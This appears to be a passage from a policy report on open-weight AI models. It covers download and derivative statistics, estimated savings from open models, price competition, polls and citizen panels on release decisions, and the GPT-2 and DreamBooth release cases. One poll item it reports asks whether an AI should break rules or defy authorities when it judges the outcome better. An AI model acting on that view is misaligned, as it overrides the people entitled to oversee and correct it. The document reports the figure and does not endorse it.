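Most downloads are of models small enough for ordinary people to run. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, because a few very large models pull up the average. The AI Wire reports that models under 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1%. Automated tests inflate the small models' share, but probably not by enough to reverse the pattern.

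Many more organisations can afford to run K3 if they rent the chips. Assuming for illustration that a chip costs $2 an hour, 24 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. A university laboratory could afford ten hours to examine the model's internal activity. A hospital that wanted K3 available all day would find the cost much harder to justify, and it would have to send its records off-site.

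Most people will pay a host by the token instead of running K3 themselves. They then need no hardware or expertise, but the host can monitor them much as the host of a closed model can, and may run a more compressed version. With open weights, however, several companies can host the same model. A customer who dislikes one host's prices or privacy terms can switch to another and keep using the model, and other hosts can keep offering it if the developer withdraws its own service. Open weights therefore benefit even people who could never run K3 themselves, but only if the licence lets enough hosts compete.

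### Who adapts shared models

A derivative is a new model made from an existing one. Many are adapters, such as LoRA files, while others are full fine-tunes or compressed copies. A dataset on Hugging Face sorts derivatives by the developer of the original model.

| Original developer | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
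| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |

By August 2026 Qwen's model total had reached 151,448 and was growing by about 180 to 210 a day, according to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The total depends on which models are counted. Hugging Face's March figure was 113,000, or over 200,000 with every model tagged "Qwen" included.

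Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the starting point for 70% of new language-model derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 also started from a Chinese model. Development has therefore spread to more people and companies while becoming more dependent on a few original developers.

Volunteers and small groups, rather than the original developers, do much of the adapting. Of 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into a format for personal computers, Qwen published 54. Without such conversions, many people could not fit the models on their machines. Converting a model does not give it new abilities, so a count of derivatives greatly overstates how many abilities people have added.

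There is much less evidence about the languages and fields in which people use shared models. Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models and datasets from their own region, partly because these suit their languages better. In February 2026, three South Korean models were among the most popular on the site at the same time, after the government had chosen five companies to build national models. South Korea is a rich country with a large technology industry, so this is weak evidence about Malawi. Hugging Face also reports that people use small models for search, document processing and coding, and that medical papers are prominent among those that lead to new models and datasets. The table above sorts derivatives by method, so it cannot show whether any of Qwen's 94,320 adapters helps a nurse who speaks Chichewa.

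Most derivatives probably have few users. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% account for 99.2% of downloads. The 85.6% figure is uncertain because it implies that only about 426,000 models have at least 200 downloads, while Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 a year earlier, in 2025. Lifetime totals do not normally fall, so the two counts must follow different rules.

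A rarely downloaded model can still be valuable. A hospital might fine-tune Qwen on its own notes and use the result for thousands of patients. It would have good reason never to upload the fine-tuned model, which would then not appear in any of these counts.

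## Economic studies of who gains

A hospital that fine-tunes Qwen instead of paying for a closed model might save money. A software company can earn income by selling the adapted model to other hospitals, and the companies that supply the chips and data centres profit as well. Economists have mostly studied the savings, because model prices are public and few companies report how much of their income depends on an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues found so few studies of the wider economic effects that they relied on an analogy with open-source software, which is projected in one study to contribute about 2.2% of global GDP in the long run. The analogy is loose because large models cost far more to run than most software.

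### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were better and cheaper. They used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, covering just under 1% of the market for models accessed through APIs. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which scored about 90% as well on graduate-level science questions.

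For each closed model that people used in June, July and August, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark in the same week. Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 in science and coding and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00. Wherever they found a match, they calculated what people would have spent if all of the closed model's use had moved to the open one. They repeated the calculation with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing between matches. Total spending would have fallen by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%.

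Nagle and Yue then applied the median to the whole market, which they estimated at $35.1 billion, to get $24.8 billion (0.706 × 35.1). This assumes that other customers behave like OpenRouter's, that benchmarks capture what customers care about, and that switching is free. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have good reasons not to switch, such as wanting a supplier they can sue or having tuned their software to one model. They also met companies that wrongly believed an open model would expose their data to competitors. The estimate is therefore best understood as the extra amount customers pay both for good reasons and by mistake, so only part of it is waste.

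The size of the market is also doubtful. The $35.1 billion is based on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Nagle and Yue treat the survey's mid-year figure, which they give as $8.6 billion, as spending in the first half of 2025, and assume rapid growth after that. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe the same survey as showing a rise from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle, which sounds more like an annual rate. If the figures were annual rates and growth continued at the same pace, the rate would have reached about $20 billion by December, and customers would have spent about $9.5 billion over the year.

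| How the 2025 market is estimated | Market | Saving at 70.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo figure as a half-year total (Nagle and Yue's choice) | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Google's token counts | $42.7 billion | $30.2 billion |
| OpenAI's estimated API revenue | $60.4 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Menlo figure as an annual rate | $9.5 billion | $6.7 billion |

Changing this one assumption removes almost three-quarters of the saving. Even the smaller saving would mostly be a transfer from closed developers to customers. The world gains overall only if the open model uses fewer resources for the same work, or if lower prices let people do things they could not afford before.

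Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models were already saving their users, compared with the cheapest closed models of equal quality. They put the savings at between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. The figure is small partly because few people used open models, and partly because some closed models, such as Google's Flash Lite series, were also very cheap.

Frank Nagle works for both MIT and the Linux Foundation, which has promoted the result to its community in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. Demirer and colleagues found a similar price gap, with open models about 90% cheaper at the same benchmark score. Several of them work for Microsoft or Amazon, which host both open and closed models. Their interests differ from the Linux Foundation's, which makes the agreement more convincing, but both teams relied heavily on OpenRouter.

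### Prices and use in 2026

OpenRouter's customers have since done much of the switching from closed to open models that Nagle and Yue imagined. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Taboga works for Italy's central bank, which has no obvious stake in the result. The venture investor Tunguz puts the open-weight share at 69.1% of classifiable tokens in mid-2026.

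Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for programmers. Mozilla gives a lower estimate of 20% of tokens, which the Open Source Initiative repeats along with a figure of 4% of revenue. Mozilla's estimate matches Nagle and Yue's results for 2025 so closely that it may not be a new measurement.

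The price gap has also changed. Taboga compares the costs of leading models at the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The last column shows the cost of running a standard set of tests, which reflects that some models use more tokens than others to reach an answer.

| Model | Type | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 |
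| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 |

K3 ranked third on these tests, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Under Nagle and Yue's rule, customers of Opus 4.8 could have switched to K3 and saved 35%, but customers of the top two models had no open model that was both better and cheaper. K3 was also the slowest of the six and cost almost four times as much to test as Grok 4.5, a closed model, so open models are not always cheaper.

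The 70.6% saving does not apply to 2026. The market has grown, with OpenRouter's weekly traffic rising from 7.5 trillion to 58 trillion tokens between January and July, which would increase the total saving. But many customers have already switched, and open models near the frontier are no longer so cheap, which would reduce it. Nobody has repeated the calculation with the new prices.

### Whether open releases make closed models cheaper

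Open weights create competition between hosts. In 2025, sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosting companies in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Hosts changed the price of an open model in 5.5% of weeks, compared with 1.8% for closed models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale.

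Customers respond to price much more when choosing between hosts of the same model than when choosing between different models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cut its price for a model by 10%, its use rose by slightly more than 10%. Aubakirova and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price across different models was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Dozens of companies can sell the same model only if its weights are open.

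It is harder to show that open releases lower the price of closed models. Du (2026) writes in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that each major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors, but presents no test of individual releases. Du finds that the overall price trend changed in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 arrived at $0.14 per million input tokens. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o that month at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, so the test cannot separate the effect of an open rival from that of a cheaper closed model. The prices of flagship models showed almost no steady decline.

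*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an open model can hold down the prices of closed models even if no customers switch to it, because they could. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe what a company would have charged without the open model.

The best evidence comes from the summer of 2026. On 30 July, three days after Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency. A forum post, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, names two improvements: 20% lower serving costs and over 15% more efficient token generation. Even if these were separate, together they would reduce costs by only about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70). That would cover the 20% price cut to the mid-range model,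 Terra, but not the cut to Luna. OpenAI either made other savings it did not list or accepted a smaller margin.

Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) connects the cuts with pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) notes that Luna at its old price would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. OpenAI did not change the price of its top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the day of the cuts.

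Competition between the closed developers explains some of what followed. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who says a price war between the two is eroding their ability to profit. Both companies again attributed the lower prices to efficiency. Their most expensive models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had come out earlier that month at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same prices as Fable 5 in June. Anthropic had, however, cut the charge for rereading earlier parts of a conversation by 75%.

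Open-weight models therefore probably helped lower the price of cheap closed models, and had less effect on the price of top models. If so, people who never use open-weight models still get some of the benefit. GPT-6 Luna launched at $0.10 per million input tokens, below the $0.14 that DeepSeek V4 Flash had cost in April, though Luna's output tokens still cost more. A customer who stays with OpenAI because of a price cut like this saves money, but Nagle and Yue's method would count that saving as a smaller benefit from switching.

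### What businesses gain besides lower bills

The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reported that business speakers at a September 2026 conference said open models and price cuts were helping them control costs. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Companies that were disappointed by switching have less reason to talk about it at conferences, so such accounts show that large savings are possible but not how common they are.

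Privacy can favour either kind of model. A bank that runs open weights on its own servers sends no data to the developer, even if the developer is Chinese. If the bank uses a Chinese company's hosted service instead, Chinese law can require that company to cooperate with the state's intelligence agencies. But many banks, hospitals and public bodies also want a supplier that guarantees how it handles data and accepts liability, and downloaded weights come with neither. An American cloud company hosting a Chinese model can offer these protections for a fee.

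Savings estimates based on token prices leave out the value of independence from a model's provider, which is easier to appreciate after something has gone wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for openness, lists control over how to run and change a model among the main reasons for adopting an open one. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers needed a replacement at once, while a company with its own copy of GLM would have been unaffected.

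There is very little evidence about the income of firms that build on open models. The growth in hosting companies shows that many investors expect to make money, but hosts that sell an identical product and keep cutting prices may not earn much. Nagle and Yue expect much of the value to go to companies that make applications, such as coding tools and customer service agents. Those companies would gain from any cheaper model, open or closed, and no study has isolated the gain from open weights.

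### Control of computing, data and distribution

Cheaper models do not necessarily make the industry less concentrated. Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI. They examined models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and accepted that open models have advantages because outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend them. But they argued that anyone who does so at scale still depends on the few companies that control the other resources. They compared this with open-source software, which large technology companies often turned to their advantage, and warned that talk of openness can strengthen those companies by shaping policy in their favour.

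Since then, the market for models has become more competitive. Du estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. Du had no sales data and relied on indirect measures, but the direction of the estimates matches the OpenRouter records. DeepSeek and Moonshot were small companies compared with Google or Microsoft. By publishing their weights, they let American and European hosts sell their models to customers who would never have sent data to China. They probably could not have grown so fast abroad with closed models.

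The rise of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in AI suggests that openness can affect competition. It is weaker evidence against Widder and colleagues, whose claim is about openness alone, because these companies had other advantages. DeepSeek and Moonshot had skilled engineers, large investments and support from the Chinese state. Alibaba, whose Qwen models lead in downloads, was already one of the world's largest cloud and retail companies.

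Computing power has stayed concentrated. DeepSeek R1 led investors to expect lower demand for chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper tokens encouraged people to use many more of them, and both open and closed models mostly ran on Nvidia's chips. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them all.

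Taboga argues that open-weight models shift profits within the industry rather than eliminating them. Customers usually buy a complete service, with software tools, reliable servers and a contract, and publishing weights provides none of these. Established companies also keep records of users' requests and corrections, which help train the next model. A rival can recover some of this information through distillation, but how much is still uncertain.

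The stock market's reaction to K3 fits this account. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35%, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%. Alibaba, which has many other ways to earn money from AI, lost less than 1%, and Nvidia lost 4.6%. Taboga warns against treating these falls as effects of K3, because company results and renewed fighting between the US and Iran also moved markets that week. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) finds that long-term US bond yields move in opposite directions after open and closed releases. Investors may expect the two to affect the economy differently, but bond prices do not show who they expect to gain. Björkegren advises a Microsoft institute on the economics of AI.

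Developers who give models away do not necessarily gain from it. In October 2026, Meta published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open. The analyst Patience (2026) notes in *Edition 15* that Meta makes no money directly from this model or from the closed one it released three days earlier. Moonshot had some paying customers, with reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June. Widder and colleagues are thus right about chips and largely right about distribution, but open weights have helped new companies take a large share of model use, though a much smaller share of the money.

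### Sharing profits or access directly

Some researchers would rather distribute the gains deliberately than rely on competition. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a company's promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. Their usual example is an annual profit above 1% of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion today. Making the promise now costs a company little because it will probably never have to pay, and a binding contract would make it hard for later managers to back out.

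No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. If all of them had signed one with a threshold of 1% of world output, it would not have paid out yet. Even Nvidia's revenue was below that threshold, at an annual rate of about $330 billion in early 2026. A clause that only developers sign would also miss the largest profits if competition from open models keeps developers' profits low while chip makers such as Nvidia prosper. A tax on profits would reach both developers and chip makers, but only in countries that can tax them.

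The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, has studied how countries could share the benefits of AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, considers sharing the money that AI earns, access to finished systems, and the resources for building AI, such as computing power. These would help different people. A Malawian ministry could use a grant of computing time to adapt a model to Chichewa, which it could not do with free access to an English chatbot. A cash transfer could pay for clinics that need electricity more than AI.

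Published weights already provide some of the access that such schemes aim for, without any treaty. But recipients must still pay for chips, and developers can stop publishing weights at any time. Governments that share access through a hosted service could restrict dangerous uses, but recipients would depend on the goodwill of the host country. Profit-sharing is still a proposal, as no international agreement yet obliges AI companies or the countries where they are based to share their profits.

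Publicly funded models have gone further. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its training text covered more than 1,000 languages. Because it is a full release, another country could build on it without asking a company for permission.

Apertus gives the public an asset that no shareholder can withdraw, but it does little to challenge the leading developers. Its larger version has one-fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3, which makes it much cheaper to run. It may be good enough for summarising documents or translating letters, but a hospital that needs the most capable model will still choose another. Taxpayers would also have to fund a successor every year or two to keep it from falling further behind. A government with less money could instead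 pay to adapt an existing open-weight model to its own languages, and accept that a foreign company had made most of the important choices.

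## Surveys and citizen deliberations on who should decide

A government that adapts a foreign open-weight model inherits choices its citizens had no part in. Pollsters, mostly in the United States, have asked people whom they would trust to oversee AI, and several AI companies have organised or funded panels of ordinary people to discuss how models should behave. Hardly any of this work addresses whether a developer should publish a model's weights.

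### Polls about release

The main exception is the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, which reports an online YouGov survey of 1,118 US voters from September 2023. It found that 47% opposed open sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The institute is a think tank that favours government limits on AI. It simplified the question because it doubted that most people would know what weights are, and some respondents may have had little idea what they were opposing. The result is also little evidence of how voters view open sourcing small models. There seems to be no newer poll on the same question.

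By contrast, Hyperdimensional's commentary *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* found that written submissions about open models were strongly in favour of them. People who write such submissions usually know the subject and often have a stake in it, while most of the voters YouGov reached had probably never thought about it. Neither group's views show what a typical citizen would think after hearing the arguments.

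Other polls use "release" to mean any launch of a model. Demand Progress (2025), a US campaign group, asked voters to choose between requiring developers to meet national safety standards "before releasing new models" and letting developers judge safety for themselves. Both options apply to closed chatbots as well as to models with downloadable weights.

Evidence about experts is even thinner. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covered machine-learning researchers' views on publication when GPT-2 was the leading example of a staged release. Those who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to favour reviewing research before publication. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the views of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public on topics including training models with public data without consent and whether AI can be creative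 or conscious. Neither survey is a good guide to what experts now think about publishing the weights of a model like GLM-5.3.

### Support for oversight, but not for one overseer

Americans agree much more on the need for oversight than on who should provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults from March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it is that someone monitors the most capable AI systems and that "a responsible entity" oversees them. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose six or more and 48% chose ten.

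The survey then asked who people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most popular answer was "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, though it could also mean distrust of every option. Among people who picked an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational or a public-private partnership. But operating a system is different from regulating it, and someone could want a company to operate AI systems and a government to regulate them.

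The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows a similar pattern among 1,330 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026. Asked how much the government had done to regulate AI, 65% said too little and only 1% were unsure. Asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were unsure. The second question did not offer companies or international bodies as options, so the 52% does not show that a majority would prefer national control to every alternative.

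Small differences in wording can change the apparent result a great deal. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives two results from its 2025 Global Dialogues, an international series of public discussions:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| If an AI system works out that breaking the rules or defying the authorities would turn out better, it should do so | 28% |
| AI could make better decisions on the participant's behalf than local elected representatives | 58% |

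The two results are compatible, because a person can think that AI would judge better than a local politician and still not want it to overrule one. Yet headlines could present the first as public rejection of rule by AI and the second as support for it. The contrast suggests that responses to a poll on model release might depend heavily on whether it mentions "powerful AI" in anyone's hands or a hospital that keeps its records on site. This was not a controlled test of wording, which would give two random groups different versions of one question.

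The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) examined whether the preferences of 1,007 likely US voters held when the wording changed. It concluded that most prefer measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. This does not show whether they think safe deployment allows open weights.

### How a representative deliberation works

Organisers hold a deliberation to find out what people would think if they had time and good information. In the standard form, they draw participants by lot and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants read a briefing on the main arguments, discuss it in small groups and question experts. In a citizens' assembly, they then write recommendations and vote on them.

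Meta's forums use a form of citizen deliberation called Deliberative Polling, which James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed in the late 1980s. According to Democracy Technologies, organisers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Participants answer the same survey before and after the discussion, so the method measures how opinions change rather than producing a jointly written recommendation. Meta says participants meet online in groups of eight to ten, with software as the moderator, and get help with internet access and childcare if they need it.

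A panel on releasing a model's weights might hear from a hospital that wants to run the model privately, a researcher who wants to examine it and a bank that expects more fraud. Members could then propose conditions, such as a six-month delay, that a yes-or-no poll would miss. The outcome would depend heavily on the briefing. If it covered only the fraud risk, members would probably vote against release, so organisers often have outsiders check the material.

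### What AI companies have asked the public

The main exercises have mostly been about how chatbots and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, should behave.

| Exercise | Who took part | Main subject | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Principles for chatbots | Advice |
| Meta, October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How agents should treat users | Advice |
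| Meta and five other companies, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | How people should use agents | Advice |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Rules for a chatbot | Trained a research model; one rule reached a product |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each required to involve at least 500 people | How models should behave | Not binding |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which answers are best | OpenAI chose which changes to adopt |
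| Global Dialogues, 2025 | More than 10,000 people in over 70 countries | Hopes, fears and trade-offs | Advice to companies and governments |

In Meta's first forum on generative AI, most participants accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations, as long as it told people. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that opinions shifted by up to 20.5% on some questions. Participants in the 2025 forum preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were more open to using them for medical or financial tasks if the user had to approve the final step. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and campaign groups had checked the briefing for balance.

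Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, between the first two of these forums, but none of the forums' guiding questions were about model release. In a separate 2025 forum, Meta came closer to the subject of control by asking 550 people who should decide the rules for wearable devices.

Anthropic's exercise gave participants more direct influence over a model, but no discussion. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project invited people to propose rules online and vote on one another's suggestions. The organisers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

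To choose among these, the organisers sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. They estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, then multiplied the two probabilities, which protects a minority from rules it strongly dislikes. If one group contains 80% of the participants, a statement that 98% of that group and 50% of the other support has 88% support overall, but scores only 0.49 (0.98 × 0.50). A statement with 90% and 85% support has 89% overall and scores 0.77. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included.

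The organisers set that cut-off so that the public list would have 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list of principles. They then trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public list showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. Anthropic had not promised to use the result in its products.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its suggested questions included when a chatbot should give medical advice and how it should discuss public figures. OpenAI says in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) that deployment of the most powerful systems needs strong public oversight, but it limited the grants to model behaviour because it could test changes in that area. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that the people some teams recruited online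 were unusually optimistic about AI, and that many teams found that opinions changed from day to day. A vote on releasing a model's weights might therefore come out differently a week later, when the release could no longer be undone.

In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI had people rank four possible answers to each of several prompts. It compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. Where people disagreed with the Spec, staff drafted changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that the company did not check the final proposals with participants, and that such an automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

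The Collective Intelligence Project says Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used its Global Dialogues to test assumptions and plan evaluations. It wants public input to become a routine part of model release decisions by 2027. It has also proposed public panels on risk assessments, API access and the speed of deployment, which would bring deliberation much closer to the choices developers now make alone.

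### Grading how much power a company hands over

Aviv Ovadya and co-authors, two of whom work at Meta, set out six Democracy Levels in *Democratic AI Is Possible*. The levels measure how much of a decision passes from a company or government to a democratic process. The last column of the table shows how they apply to publishing weights.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | A decision on whether to publish weights |
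|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel advises, and the company interprets the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | The panel's answer stands unless the company vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must follow the panel if that is legal and feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel meets whenever a new model passes an agreed threshold |
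| 5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and co-authors place Anthropic's exercise at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by specifying in advance how it would edit the public's rules and on what grounds it could reject them, and level 3 by promising to adopt the result.

Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3 was at level 0. The company consulted security partners first, but expert advice can improve a decision without making it more democratic. Z.ai picked the partners for their expertise, and they did not represent the people whom the model might affect. The same is true of the outside reviewers who commented on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

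A higher level is not always better, because if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, binding a company to their answer may only lock in a mistake. Ovadya and co-authors therefore also assess the quality of the process, the company's ability to carry out the result, and public trust. They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision has large effects on outsiders who cannot easily opt out, such as a decision to publish a model that is good at hacking.

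### Consultation without authority

Critics object that companies choose what to ask the public and keep the power to decide. The Odyssean Institute's *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* says OpenAI's grants look more like market research than democracy and have no connection to its decisions about release. It also argues that Anthropic's participants were poorly prepared, since their proposals included "AI should be more convenient". The institute promotes its own method of public deliberation, so it has an interest in finding fault with others. Himmelreich, whom it cites, would rather improve existing institutions than add more participation.

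The comparison with market research is partly fair. One of the guiding questions in the 2025 forum run by Meta and its partners was where users see the most value in AI agents, which is also a product research question. But the public's advice had some effect, though only where the companies agreed with it. OpenAI changed its Model Spec, and Meta says an earlier forum led it to offer a tool that detects abusive speech in virtual worlds.

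In Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI*, the political scientist Henry Farrell makes a different criticism, that enthusiasts for deliberation tend to neglect organised groups and parties. A panel disbands after it reports, but a patients' association or a trade union can keep pressing a company that ignores it.

The organisers reply that these are early steps. OpenAI said its grants complement government regulation, not replace it. Ovadya and co-authors warn that taking on too much at once can backfire, and would judge companies by whether they improve on current practice. They add that developers can act faster than governments and have models that cross borders. Meta and Stanford have also responded to criticism. In its account of the 2024 forum, the Stanford lab promises both more disclosure of how Meta uses the results and calls to tell past participants what became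 of their advice.

This defence is good for a first experiment, but it weakens each time a company repeats the exercise without giving up any power. Meta has held forums since 2022, and its 2025 forum was still advisory. A developer could move to level 2 on its next release of weights by publishing its grounds for a veto before a panel meets. It could still stop a dangerous release, but would have to explain any veto.

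Meta has already accepted stronger limits on how it moderates content. Its Oversight Board, whose members are not meant to represent the public, makes binding decisions about individual posts. Ovadya and co-authors place this power at level 4. No AI developer appears to have given a representative panel similar power over whether to publish a model's weights.

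## Case studies of release decisions and government responses

For now, companies choose what to publish, and governments usually respond after publication. Researchers can reconstruct particular decisions to learn what a developer feared, what it did and what followed. A single case can show that something is possible, such as a leak within a week of release, but not how often it happens or what a different decision would have led to. The best-known cases are also a biased sample, because successful restrictions rarely make the news.

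### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the 355 million and 774 million weight versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

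OpenAI and its outside partners studied the risks of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

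Some people concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and kept a useful model from researchers who could have checked its claims. Others thought the caution had worked. The absence of misuse fits both views. A better clue came in August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published a full-size copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. No known wave of abuse followed, so OpenAI's last two months of delay probably prevented little. The copy also shows that a developer can stage a release only until someone else publishes an equivalent.

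GPT-2 is poor evidence about the danger of current models, since Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many weights and can write working attacks on software. It is more useful as a precedent for how to make release decisions. OpenAI stated its fears in advance, gave outsiders time to test them, and released the full model when the evidence was reassuring.

### Two restrictions that failed

In August 2022 Google described DreamBooth, a way to fine-tune an image generator on three to five photographs of a subject and place that subject in new scenes. Its researchers warned that malicious people might use such images to mislead viewers, and Google released neither its code nor Imagen, the image generator it had used. But the paper explained the method, and Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion three days earlier. Seger and colleagues recount that one person needed only 11 days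 to make the technique work with Stable Diffusion, and then shared the result.

Google had withheld the code and the image generator, the parts of DreamBooth that were easiest to replace. A good programmer can rewrite code from a detailed paper, and Stable Diffusion took the place of the generator. Withholding the paper as well would have delayed replication longer but deprived other researchers of the method. Google was right about the danger, though. The deepfake models on Civitai generate new images of particular women, as DreamBooth did of particular dogs, and most of them use methods that need less computing power.

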